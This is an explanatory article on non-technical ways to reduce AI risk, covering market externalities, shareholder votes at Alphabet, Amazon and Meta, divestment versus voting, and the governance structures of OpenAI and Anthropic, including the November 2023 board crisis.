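# Non-technical approaches to reducing AI risk: investors, employees, customers, courts and reputation

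## How outside pressure is meant to make AI safer

Non-technical approaches to reducing AI risk try to change how AI companies behave without working on the models themselves. Shareholders file proposals, employees resign or sign statements, customers cancel subscriptions, bereaved families sue, and advocacy groups publish grades for the companies. Most of this effort is aimed at frontier AI companies, the few firms that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The risks range from harms that have already reached the courts, such as the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots, to catastrophes that have not happened, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the loss of human control over advanced systems.

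Technical alignment, the better-known route to safer AI, is research and engineering meant to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. For example, researchers train a model on human judgements of its answers or build monitors that watch what it does. Management decides how many people work on alignment, how long to test before a release, and whether to hold back a model that fails. A lever is a way for someone outside a company's top management to influence these decisions and so change what the company does. If an engineer invents a safer training method, which is alignment work, and then threatens to quit unless the company adopts it, the threat is a lever.

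### Why a company may spend too little on safety

If someone uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, the classmate is harmed while the company behind the generator keeps the subscription fee. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who make the decisions and profit from them. A company that never pays for a harm has little financial reason to prevent it, and even less when the harm comes late, is spread over many people or is hard to trace to one product.

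*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists, who judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks and placed the most responsibility on developers and on bodies such as governments and regulators. Users can stop paying for AI products, but members of the public who don't use them have no payments to withhold.

Even a company that wanted to pay for the largest harms could not. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported the company's warning that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims would bear any losses that insurance and the company's own assets did not cover. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO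 filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing gives little space to the risks for everyone else, and called for a second kind of prospectus. This imbalance is to be expected, because a prospectus exists to warn buyers of shares about their own losses, and there is no equivalent document for bystanders.

Safety spending can fall short even among businesses that trade with one another. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a supply chain in which one provider sells access to a language model and several competing firms use it. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each agency over the access fee. Each agency adds safety training of its own, and the agencies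 compete for customers. An agency's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / N^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, N is the effective amount of safety training data from both sources, b sets how expensive the remaining errors are, and β sets how quickly more data removes them.

Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. The provider may spend less than would maximise either the industry's profit or the welfare of the whole market. It pays the full cost of safety work that helps every agency, but recovers only the share of the gain that it can negotiate in fees. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and counts an accident only through the reputational damage or penalties a firm suffers. The shortfall is therefore in safety that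 the market already rewards, and it doesn't include harm to bystanders that has no consequences for the firm.

Rivalry among the frontier companies is a separate problem. A company that tests for two more months loses sales, and a competitor may release first in that time. If every company reasons this way, all of them may test less than each would like, which makes safety a collective-action problem. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it was concerned about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions", and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites this passage as a reason for laboratories to coordinate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its safety policy's commitment to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as quoted in the essay *The Trillion-Dollar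 Pause*. Eight months later, Mills (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic had admitted in its prospectus that its models' capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and check the matching safety measures.

Competition can also favor safety. Tsoy's travel agencies, for example, compete partly by having fewer accidents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems among the things that can change the outcome. Most forms of outside pressure are meant to create such conditions where they are missing, either by making the company lose something when it causes harm or by reducing what it loses when it delays.

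### Three kinds of lever

Institutional levers change who has the authority to make a company's decisions. Anthropic has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. A director elected by such a trust could, in principle, vote to delay a profitable release without fearing the shareholders.

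Market levers change who buys from, invests in, works for or insures a company. A bank, for example, might refuse to buy an AI system until an independent tester has examined it. If enough revenue depends on such customers, paying for the test costs the company less than losing them. Lawsuits mostly belong in this category too, because damages make a company pay for harm that others would otherwise bear.

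Reputational pressure changes who receives praise or shame. An advocacy group might grade AI companies' safety practices each year and publish the results, so that a journalist or prospective recruit can ask the company with the lowest grade to explain it.

In practice, one kind of pressure often leads to another. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could damage its reputation and cause customers to delay or forgo purchases. Pressure can also serve goals other than safety. *15 Levers to Influence Frontier AI Companies* (Wehner, 2025) gives the example of SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that made an investment in OpenAI conditional on a change in how OpenAI was governed. OpenAI then attempted to convert itself into a for-profit business. This market pressure had an institutional effect, but SoftBank's condition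 was not greater safety.

Private pressure often aims to bring about government rules. Campaigners may press a company in the hope that this leads to a law, or they may use an existing law, as plaintiffs do. Voluntary standards can also become binding. Legislators may adopt them, as Wehner notes, and buyers may write them into contracts. Wehner also warns that an industry may regulate itself to avoid stricter rules.

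Part of the interest in private pressure comes from low expectations of legislators. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US experts to rate 11 categories of measure over three rounds in early 2025. The experts thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, as the most promising measures, and mandatory audits and mandatory standards as among the least promising, but they weren't very enthusiastic about any of them. The low ratings partly reflect doubt that a measure will pass, rather than doubt that it would work. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum raises safety investment, but a strict one cuts profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

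### From pressure to lower risk

Outside pressure is meant to make AI safer in four steps: an AI company comes under pressure, makes a promise or concession, changes its conduct, and lowers the risk. The process can fail after any of the first three steps.

Northgate AI, an invented company, has a chatbot that can explain laboratory methods. Pension funds that own its shares fear that the chatbot could help someone make a dangerous virus. They propose outside testing at the annual meeting, where the proposal gets 35 per cent of the votes, and newspapers report it. Northgate responds by publicly promising that independent biologists will examine every new model before release. This is a safety commitment, a public promise to test, disclose, limit or halt something for safety.

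Northgate keeps its promise and gives four hired biologists five days with its next model. They find that it offers real help with two steps of a dangerous procedure. Their contract gives them no power to delay the release, so Northgate publishes a summary and releases the model on the planned date, with a filter that users learn to evade within a week. The pension funds got what they asked for and can fairly report a victory, but anyone who wants to make the virus has the same help he would have had without the campaign.

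The funds' demand was weak because it did not require a bad test result to block the release. With that requirement, the same votes might have achieved something. Even then, a rival might have sold an equally capable model without testing it, leaving the public in about as much danger.

The evidence also gets weaker at each step from outside pressure to lower risk. Outsiders can count votes and read promises, but they have more trouble seeing what companies do, because the companies hold the records of their own testing and choose what to publish. Risk is the hardest to assess, because ten years without a catastrophe give little evidence of how likely a rare one is, and a model's test results before release do not reliably predict how it will behave in use. Campaigns therefore tend to report their results in votes and promises, which are the steps furthest from the harm.

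### What would have happened anyway

Even when risk falls after a pressure campaign, the campaign may not have caused the drop, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

If Northgate had given its biologists a veto after the shareholder vote, it would be hard to tell whether the vote was the cause. Its lawyers might already have recommended a veto after a lawsuit against a competitor, or a large customer might have asked for one that month. Or the company's safety staff might have argued for a veto all year and finally got a hearing because of the vote, in which case the vote mattered but would have achieved nothing without the staff. Accounts from the people involved are unreliable, because a company that gives in has reason to present the change as its own idea to avoid inviting another campaign, and campaigners who need donations have reason to claim the credit.

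Researchers can't test the effect of outside pressure the way they test a drug, by giving it to one group and withholding it from another, because there are few frontier AI companies, they all watch one another, and most face several pressures at once. Some cases still provide better evidence than others, such as when an investor writes a condition into a contract, a court forces the release of dated internal messages, or the companies under pressure change while similar ones do not.

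Whether outside pressure makes AI safer depends as much on what rivals would do as on what the targeted company would do. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that Kaplan defended Anthropic's change of policy by arguing that one company's pause does not make the world safer while the rest of the industry moves ahead at full speed. If he is right, a campaign that wins a pause from a single company changes that company's conduct but not the overall risk. The argument is convenient for a company that would rather not pause. It also depends on things that are hard to establish, such as how quickly the others would catch up and whether any of them would slow down in response.

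### Two maps of the field

The database behind the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* holds more than 2,200 measures, taken from 47 frameworks. They range from changes in how developers build AI systems to ways of helping society adapt. Wehner's much narrower list sorts 15 levers into four groups and covers only what acts directly on AI companies and the people inside them.

| Wehner's group | Levers | How they relate to the three kinds |
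|---|---|---|
| Direct work | Join the company; build something it can use; collaborate with it | Largely technical work, though employees also gain a voice in decisions |
| Governance | Regulate it; sue it; set standards for it | Government rules, with lawsuits and standards open to private parties |
| Improving decisions | Convince its staff; spread ideas among them; set social expectations | Reputational, together with plain persuasion |
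| Economic | Invest in it; sell to it; buy from it; shape its market; change its supply of talent; insure it | Market, though an investment can also buy votes |

The forms of outside pressure differ greatly in who can use them. Nvidia, which designs the chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them, have market shares above 90 per cent, according to Wehner, and AI companies have no other supplier to turn to. A chatbot subscriber can easily switch to a similar product, but losing one subscriber makes no difference to the company. In 2025 Wehner found boycotts much less common in AI safety than in the animal rights or environmental movements.

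Several of these forms of pressure have drawbacks. Investors who buy influence also fund faster development. Outside testers need the company's goodwill, which may make them less frank, and the company may use the partnership for safetywashing, which means presenting ordinary product or capability work as progress on safety. Insurance doesn't work for an existential catastrophe, because nobody would be left to collect the payout.

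Ordinary investors could not buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic when Wehner wrote in September 2025. Anthropic's October 2026 filing set out a plan to sell shares to the public, but the buyers would have little say. According to the prospectus cover, a company set up by the seven co-founders would hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Wehner spent one day thinking about the list and did not analyse how well any of the methods works. The list is useful for seeing where people can put pressure on a company.

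RAND, an American research organisation, took a more systematic approach. For *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) reviewed the literature, interviewed practitioners in business and civil society, and observed five tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined situation. They start from the view that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time, because private firms do most of the frontier work and the technology advances faster than regulation. They identify three roles for people and organisations outside government.

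The companies that build and use AI should manage the risks closest to them. Frontier developers and cloud providers should have a separate risk management team, a formal way to escalate concerns, and written safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its purpose. A small firm that only uses AI could start by putting a named executive in charge, listing its AI uses, roughly ranking their risks, and giving a human a way to override consequential decisions.

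Large purchasers, investors, insurers and industry consortia could apply market pressure by writing safety criteria into their contracts and into the checks they make on a company before committing money. The remaining role concerns society more than the AI companies. Employers, unions, charities and community organisations could plan for lost jobs, pay for retraining and give the public credible information.

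Cibralic and colleagues consider these actions feasible under existing law and market conditions. Interviews and exercises are a reasonable way to learn what people in such positions think they could do. They are weaker evidence of what those people would do with real money at stake, since a purchaser in an exercise doesn't have to give up a product. Neither method can show that the actions would reduce risk.

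*Beyond Regulation*, a commentary from the Institute for Sustainable Development, criticises RAND for relying too much on voluntary governance and on the firms that use AI, and for underestimating corporate self-interest. It compares the approach to giving car buyers a blueprint for making their own seatbelts, and would make the manufacturer liable. The objection is strong against the advice on internal risk management, which a developer can adopt on paper and ignore under pressure. It is weaker against conditions set by buyers, investors and insurers, because these appeal to the developer's self-interest. However, such conditions require a buyer willing to go without the best product, or an investor willing to vote against managers who are making the fund money.

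## Investors: shareholder votes at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta

Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Amazon, Meta or Alphabet, Google's parent company. Shareholders vote on directors and on proposals from other shareholders at each company's annual meeting, in late May or early June. More than 175 of these proposals reached a vote at the three companies in five years, and in 2026 the number about AI reached double figures for the first time, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser that funds pay for advice on how to vote.

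### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Rule 14a-8 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share markets, lets an investor submit one shareholder proposal of up to 500 words to a company. The investor must have held $2,000 worth of the company's shares for three years, or $25,000 worth for one. The company must print the proposal in its proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before the meeting, unless the rule allows the company to leave it out. The board normally adds a reply urging shareholders to vote against it.

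Most shareholders vote online or by post before the meeting, and many funds consult a proxy adviser's recommendations. In 2026, proposals on social matters at large and mid-sized US companies averaged 34 per cent support when the proxy adviser ISS backed them and 10 per cent when it didn't, according to the law firm Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights*. ISS may have swayed those votes, or the funds may have disliked the same proposals as ISS for their own reasons. Even a majority vote usually doesn't oblige the company to act (Raimonde, 2026, *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*).

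A company that wanted to leave out a proposal used to write to the SEC's staff, arguing, for example, that the proposal concerned ordinary business or that the company had already done what the investor wanted. If the staff agreed, they replied that they would not recommend action against the company, and this informal reply settled most disputes without a court. The staff stopped answering most such letters in November 2025 and stopped entirely on 14 August 2026 (Keel, May and Pustulka, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*). A company now decides for itself, and an investor who objects has to sue.

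SEC chairman Paul Atkins has argued that the first season without review went smoothly. He cited exclusion figures in line with earlier years and only six lawsuits, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. Amazon's case is less reassuring. In 2025 it gave notice that it meant to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed about five, the filers withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon gave notice on seven, and none reached the ballot. If a third had survived, as in 2025, shareholders would have voted on two or three more proposals. But seven is a small sample, and the staff might have sided with Amazon on most of them.

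On 16 September 2026 the SEC went further and proposed to abolish the rule. Its main reason, given in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), is that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency. State law and each company's governing documents would then determine whether investors could put proposals on the ballot. A second change would make it easier for managers who hold shareholders' proxies to vote those shares against proposals that the company had left off its ballot. A shareholder could prevent this by ticking a box.

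In *Lobby Day*, a set of talking points against the plan, McRitchie (2026) objects that boards can often rewrite bylaws without asking shareholders. He adds that the SEC estimated savings of about $39.6 million a year across all companies but put no dollar value on any benefit of the rule. Public comments closed on 20 November, and he expects a final vote could come before the 2027 meetings. Experts interviewed for *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) say opponents may be able to delay the change in court. If it goes through, an investor's chance of raising AI safety at an annual meeting could depend on the state where the company is incorporated.

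### What the AI proposals asked for

According to Glass Lewis, average support for AI proposals at the three companies was 21.4 per cent in 2024, 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026. The fall in 2026 came more from a changed mix of proposals than from investors changing their minds. Support for a request about the data used to train AI was 12.4 per cent at Alphabet in 2025 and 12.3 per cent in 2026, and at Meta it rose from 9.9 to 10.2 per cent. Support for a request about AI and climate targets at Amazon fell from 20.1 to 18.4 per cent. But the 2026 ballots also included some very unpopular proposals, such as one for a worker-focused AI advisory council at Amazon, which got almost no votes.

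Most of the proposals were requests for a report. In the climate proposal, filed at all three companies, shareholders asked how each company would meet its emissions commitments given the electricity that AI data centres need. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed the training data proposal, which concerned risks to the business and to "public welfare" from improper use of other people's data. Alphabet's shareholders also voted on proposals for reports about AI-generated misinformation and about water. The water proposal, quoted in PRI's *Report on water usage and AI development at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, was for a report on how the company's water use fitted its duty to maximise long-term shareholder value.

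None of the AI proposals that Glass Lewis describes from these three years was about catastrophic risk. The closest was a request that Alphabet add oversight of AI to the charter of its audit committee, the directors who check the accounts. It got 3.7 per cent of the vote. Nobody asked for anything like the outside testing that Northgate's pension funds wanted, or for a bad result to block a release. A coalition of investors brought together by the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit organisation, has also pressed technology companies on AI, but it demanded that they publish ethical principles.

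The topics partly reflect who files the requests. Church pension funds, climate campaigners and conservative groups filed most of those at Alphabet, each about a concern it already had. The topics also reflect what other investors will support. A report costs little and commits the company to nothing, so a fund can vote for one without claiming to know how to run an AI laboratory. But a company can publish the full report and still train its models exactly as before.

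### The founders' votes at Alphabet

Alphabet has dual-class shares, which give some holders, usually founders, many votes per share. Its Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten, and its Class C shares, which make up 45 per cent of all shares, carry none. At the record date for the 2026 meeting, Larry Page held 389.1 million Class B shares and Sergey Brin 358.9 million, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). The two founders therefore had about 7,480 million of the 14,181 million votes, or 52.7 per cent. If every Class A share had been voted for a proposal and every Class B share against it, the proposal would have failed with 41 per cent of the vote.

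The published results therefore reveal little about what other investors think. Alphabet doesn't report votes by share class, but it is possible to estimate them from the totals it filed with the SEC on 11 June 2026, which *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) reproduces. The training data proposal got 1,511 million votes for and 10,807 million against. With about 52 million abstentions, which Alphabet includes in the total, that makes 12,370 million:

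1,511 / 12,370 = 12.2 per cent

The next step is to suppose that all 8,358 million Class B votes went against the proposal and to take them out of the total:

1,511 / (12,370 − 8,358) = about 38 per cent

Page and Brin don't own all the Class B shares. Taking out only their votes gives a lower figure, because the other Class B holders stay in the total:

1,511 / (12,370 − 7,480) = about 31 per cent

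| Proposal at Alphabet, 2026 | Votes for (millions) | As counted | Without Page and Brin | Without any Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 3,847 | 31.1% | 79% | 96% |
| Report on AI training data | 1,511 | 12.2% | 31% | 38% |
| Report on AI misinformation | 1,146 | 9.3% | 23% | 29% |
| AI oversight in audit committee charter | 461 | 3.7% | 9% | 11% |
| Report on water and AI | 185 | 1.5% | 4% | 5% |

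Both estimates assume that all the removed shares voted no. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* calls this assumption conservative, but it gives the highest support that outside investors could have shown. If some Class B holders did not vote, the calculation removes votes against the proposal that came from Class A. If some voted yes, it counts their yes votes as Class A votes. On the same assumption, about three in ten Class A votes were not cast on the proposal, so the 38 per cent is a share of Class A votes cast.

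Microsoft provides a rough check on the estimates for Alphabet, because it has no special class of shares for founders. In December 2024, a similar request there from the National Legal and Policy Center won about 36 per cent of the votes. The shareholders and the year were different, but the result suggests that the upper estimate for Alphabet is plausible. Even with that much support, the proposal would be defeated, and it concerns data rather than dangerous capabilities.

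The founders' votes can also stop a proposal from coming back. If shareholders have voted on a subject twice in five years, Rule 14a-8 lets the company leave it off the ballot when the latest result was under 15 per cent. Alphabet shareholders voted on the training data proposal in 2025 and 2026, and the latest result was 12.2 per cent, so the company can exclude it in 2027, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats it as eligible to return. Without the founders' votes, it would have easily cleared 15 per cent.

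Meta's founder has even tighter control, with 60.8 per cent of the votes by Glass Lewis's figures. Buyers of Anthropic's shares will be in a similar position. An equal vote is the only thing that nearly all outside investors at Alphabet appear to want, and the founders can refuse it every year.

Giving every share an equal vote would not necessarily make AI safer. Founders with voting control can ignore shareholders who want faster releases as well as those who want caution, and outside investors have shown more interest in returns than in AI risk. The dual-class structure does make the handling of catastrophic risk depend heavily on what two or three people believe.

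### Concessions before the vote

People who file proposals often care less about the percentage of votes they win than about the discussion a filing starts. Kelly Poole of As You Sow, a non-profit group behind the climate proposals, told Raimonde that the aim is to signal concern and educate other investors. A company may also privately offer something to get the filer to withdraw the proposal before a vote. Vote counts miss these successes, but a withdrawal can also mean that the filer gave up.

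*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits one AI proposal, about the audit committee's charter, with getting the company to act before the vote. Alphabet set up a separate board Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, then cited it as a reason to vote the proposal down. Court documents give a different cause for the new committee, although the sequence makes it look like a concession to the proposal.

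In 2021 two public pension funds, from Detroit and Bucks County, sued Alphabet's directors and executives for failing to stop breaches of competition law. This was a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf because its directors won't. On 9 April 2025 the two sides agreed the main terms of a settlement centred on the new committee. According to Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025), a lawyer for the defendants told the judge that "the committee is a hundred percent this lawsuit" and that the company would not otherwise have agreed to it. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reports that the judge entered the final judgment on 22 October 2025. The board formed the committee that same month.

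The lawyers on both sides had a motive to credit the suit for the committee, because they wanted the judge to approve the deal and the funds' lawyers wanted their fees. But the dates support their account, since Alphabet had accepted the committee fourteen months before the 2026 vote. Earlier questions from investors about AI might have made the board readier to agree, though the defence lawyer's statement makes that unlikely. In his letter to shareholders, Alphabet's chair, John Hennessy, described the committee as reflecting the board's "commitment to robust oversight".

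Shareholders did change Alphabet's board, but through a lawsuit about competition. It is harder to tell whether they changed the company's conduct. The committee oversees legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, which could include many risks from AI, and it met once in 2025. Alphabet also promised to spend $500 million on compliance within ten years. Scott+Scott described this as nearly four times what the company spent on regulatory readiness in the previous three years. Spread evenly, the $500 million comes to $50 million a year, compared with roughly $42 million a year before. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), the judge noted that Alphabet had promised a total of $500 million, not an additional $500 million, and asked how much it had been expecting to spend.

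There is better evidence that votes matter in ordinary corporate governance. McRitchie cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, who compared governance proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. Companies in the two groups should be much alike, so any later difference between them is probably due to the vote. Passing was associated with a 1.3 per cent rise in the share price beyond what market movements would predict. The design is convincing, but it measures gains to shareholders, and it applies to votes near 50 per cent, which AI proposals at the three companies haven't come close to.

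### Selling the shares or keeping the vote

An investor who dislikes what a company does can also sell their shares. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compared selling with voting in a model where companies can pay to stop causing harm. Some investors in the model care only about money, and others also give at least a little weight to the effects on strangers.

Selling shares pushes the price down, which attracts investors who don't mind the harm, and their buying pushes the price most of the way back up. The company reforms only if the remaining fall in its price is larger than the cost of reform. By contrast, a shareholder voting on reform weighs her small part of the cost against the benefit to everyone. Suppose reform costs the company $100 million and spares the public $300 million of harm, and she owns one ten-millionth of the shares. Her part of the cost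 is $10. If her vote decides the matter, society gains $200 million after the cost to all shareholders. She needs to care about other people only very slightly for that to be worth $10 to her.

Broccardo and colleagues found that if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, voting achieves the best result for society. Selling shares does so only if everybody cares a good deal about society. If most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting, but neither generally achieves the best result.

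Alphabet differs from the model in two ways. Its shareholders can't bind the managers with an ordinary proposal, and most of the votes belong to Page and Brin, who would lose a fortune from a costly reform, rather than to the small investors who might each give up $10.

Selling might then seem the better choice, but its effect is small. Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, worked out how much it raises a company's cost of capital, the return that investors require before they will fund it. In a simplified form, which treats the targeted shares as about as volatile as the market, the increase is

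P × s / (1 − s) × d × (1 − ρ²)

where P is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds, s is the fraction of all wealth belonging to investors who refuse to hold the targeted companies, d is those companies' fraction of the market, and ρ is the correlation between their returns and those of other shares. The remaining investors have to hold more of the targeted shares than they would like, and they want compensation for a lopsided portfolio. If the targeted shares rise and fall with everything else, ρ is close to 1, the portfolio is hardly any riskier, and the compensation is tiny.

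For example, suppose investors with a tenth of all wealth sell their shares in a group of AI companies that make up a fifth of the market. With P at 6 per cent and ρ at 0.9, the companies' cost of capital rises by 0.06 × 0.111 × 0.2 × 0.19, or about 0.025 percentage points. A company that needed to earn 8 per cent on a new data centre would now need to earn 8.025 per cent, and would almost certainly still build it. Using data on US shares, Berk and van Binsbergen estimated the effect of existing ethical divestment at less than a hundredth of a percentage point. They calculated that investors with more than 80 per cent of all wealth would have to divest to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point, and they advised people who want influence to keep their shares and vote.

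The small effect in the formula matters even less to a company that doesn't need its shareholders' money. Alphabet's operations brought in $164.7 billion of cash in 2025. It spent $91.4 billion on data centres and other capital investments and $45.7 billion on buying back its own shares. A younger company that must sell new shares to pay for computing is more exposed, because investors who refuse to buy can leave it short of cash. The formula also leaves out publicity. A well-known fund that sells its shares and explains why might embarrass a company or discourage recruits, and this reputational pressure wouldn't depend on the share price.

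### Investors who own the whole market

Large pension funds and index funds hold shares in nearly every listed company, so they can lose money when one company harms others. If an AI company's product makes fraud easier, a fund that holds shares in that company also holds shares in the banks that pay for the fraud. Condon (2020), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, used this reasoning to argue that large diversified investors have a financial reason to make oil companies cut their emissions, even at a cost to those companies.

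Reducing catastrophic AI risk can look very profitable for investors with broad holdings. Suppose a group of funds owns $5 trillion in shares, including 6 per cent of an AI company. If the company delayed a model at a cost of $20 billion, the funds would bear $1.2 billion of it. But if the delay made a catastrophe that wipes out the market 0.1 percentage points less likely, it would be worth $5 billion to them. An investor who owned shares only in the AI company would have much less reason to support the delay.

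The argument depends heavily on that tenth of a point, which nobody can measure and which could be close to zero if a rival released a similar model anyway. A diversified fund also owns the AI company's suppliers and customers, which may lose from a delay. And the fund has no financial reason to count harm to people whose losses don't affect share prices. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) raised related objections about climate change, where much of the damage falls outside the portfolios of the big American fund managers. The managers' incentives are even weaker than their funds', because they earn a small fee on their clients' gains and would face the full political backlash from a fight with Alphabet.

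The big funds' behavior supports these doubts. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have pulled back from supporting environmental proposals, according to Raimonde. At Alphabet, the proposal to add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter got 461 million votes. Vanguard's funds held about 494 million Class A shares in February 2024, when Vanguard last reported a combined figure, so unless they have sold some since, they can't all have voted for it. They may have judged it a poor proposal, since Alphabet already had its new committee.

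Investors for Paris Compliance, a Canadian group, tried for several years to use shareholder pressure to hold banks and large polluters to their climate promises. In May 2026 it announced it was closing. It had concluded that pressure from investors "only works at the margins" and that managing a risk to the whole system would take laws and regulation.

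## Company structure: OpenAI's non-profit board and Anthropic's trust

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected safety and profit to conflict one day, and both tried to settle that conflict in advance through the structure of their companies. OpenAI's founders put a charity in charge of the business, and Anthropic's gave a trust the right to choose most of the directors. On paper, these structures give people with no money at stake far more power over an AI company than shareholders who file proposals have at Alphabet or Meta.

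### OpenAI's charity and the cap on profits

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory funded by donations. Training large models cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take money from investors. The non-profit's board kept legal control of the subsidiary, including the power to hire and fire the chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board. In the subsidiary's operating agreement, OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

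OpenAI also capped investors' profits. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the non-profit. If a $10 million investment grew to be worth $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get $2 billion. Later investors had lower caps. The cap determined who would own the wealth if AI made the company enormously rich, but it did little to weaken the profit motive before then, because an investor hoping for a hundredfold return has plenty of reason to want fast growth.

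### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023 the non-profit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. Employees were waiting to sell some of their shares to a group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

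On Friday 17 November, the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but gave no examples. Microsoft heard the news shortly before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed him.

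On Saturday 18 November, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that neither wrongdoing nor the company's safety practices had prompted the board's decision. Investors pressed for Altman's return that day, and the board began talking to him.

On Sunday 19 November, Altman came to OpenAI's office on a visitor's badge to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Around midnight in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

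On **Monday 20 November**, employees published a letter telling the board to reinstate the two men and resign. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for the new team at Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted it.

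Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The employees' share sale went ahead a few months later.

### Why the board lost

Nobody legally overruled the directors. The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review Altman's firing, and it concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion. But the board had authority only over OpenAI as a legal entity, which could lose most of what made it valuable. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Microsoft owned the computers and had a licence to use much of OpenAI's technology. If it had also hired the staff, it could probably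 have rebuilt much of the laboratory itself.

Microsoft's offer also undermined the board's last resort, which was to close the company. According to the staff letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. That position is defensible for a charity devoted to safe AI, which might one day have to close a dangerous laboratory. But in November 2023, closing OpenAI would have sent most of its researchers to Microsoft, which no charity controlled, and that was arguably worse than giving in, even by the directors' own standard.

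Employees also had a financial reason to sign. Someone who had planned to sell $1 million of shares in the Thrive deal stood to lose the sale, and perhaps the value of the shares as well. Others may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, or because everyone around them was signing, and the number of signatures doesn't show how much each motive mattered. The employees had leverage because so many of them signed. OpenAI could not have carried on without 700 of its 770 employees, whereas it could dismiss three safety researchers in October 2026 and continue operating.

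The directors may also have lost because they explained themselves badly. Sutskever later testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The staff had seen none of this when they decided whether to sign. If the board had published its evidence on the Friday, it might have divided them, although Microsoft's offer and the pending share sale would still have given them reasons to sign.

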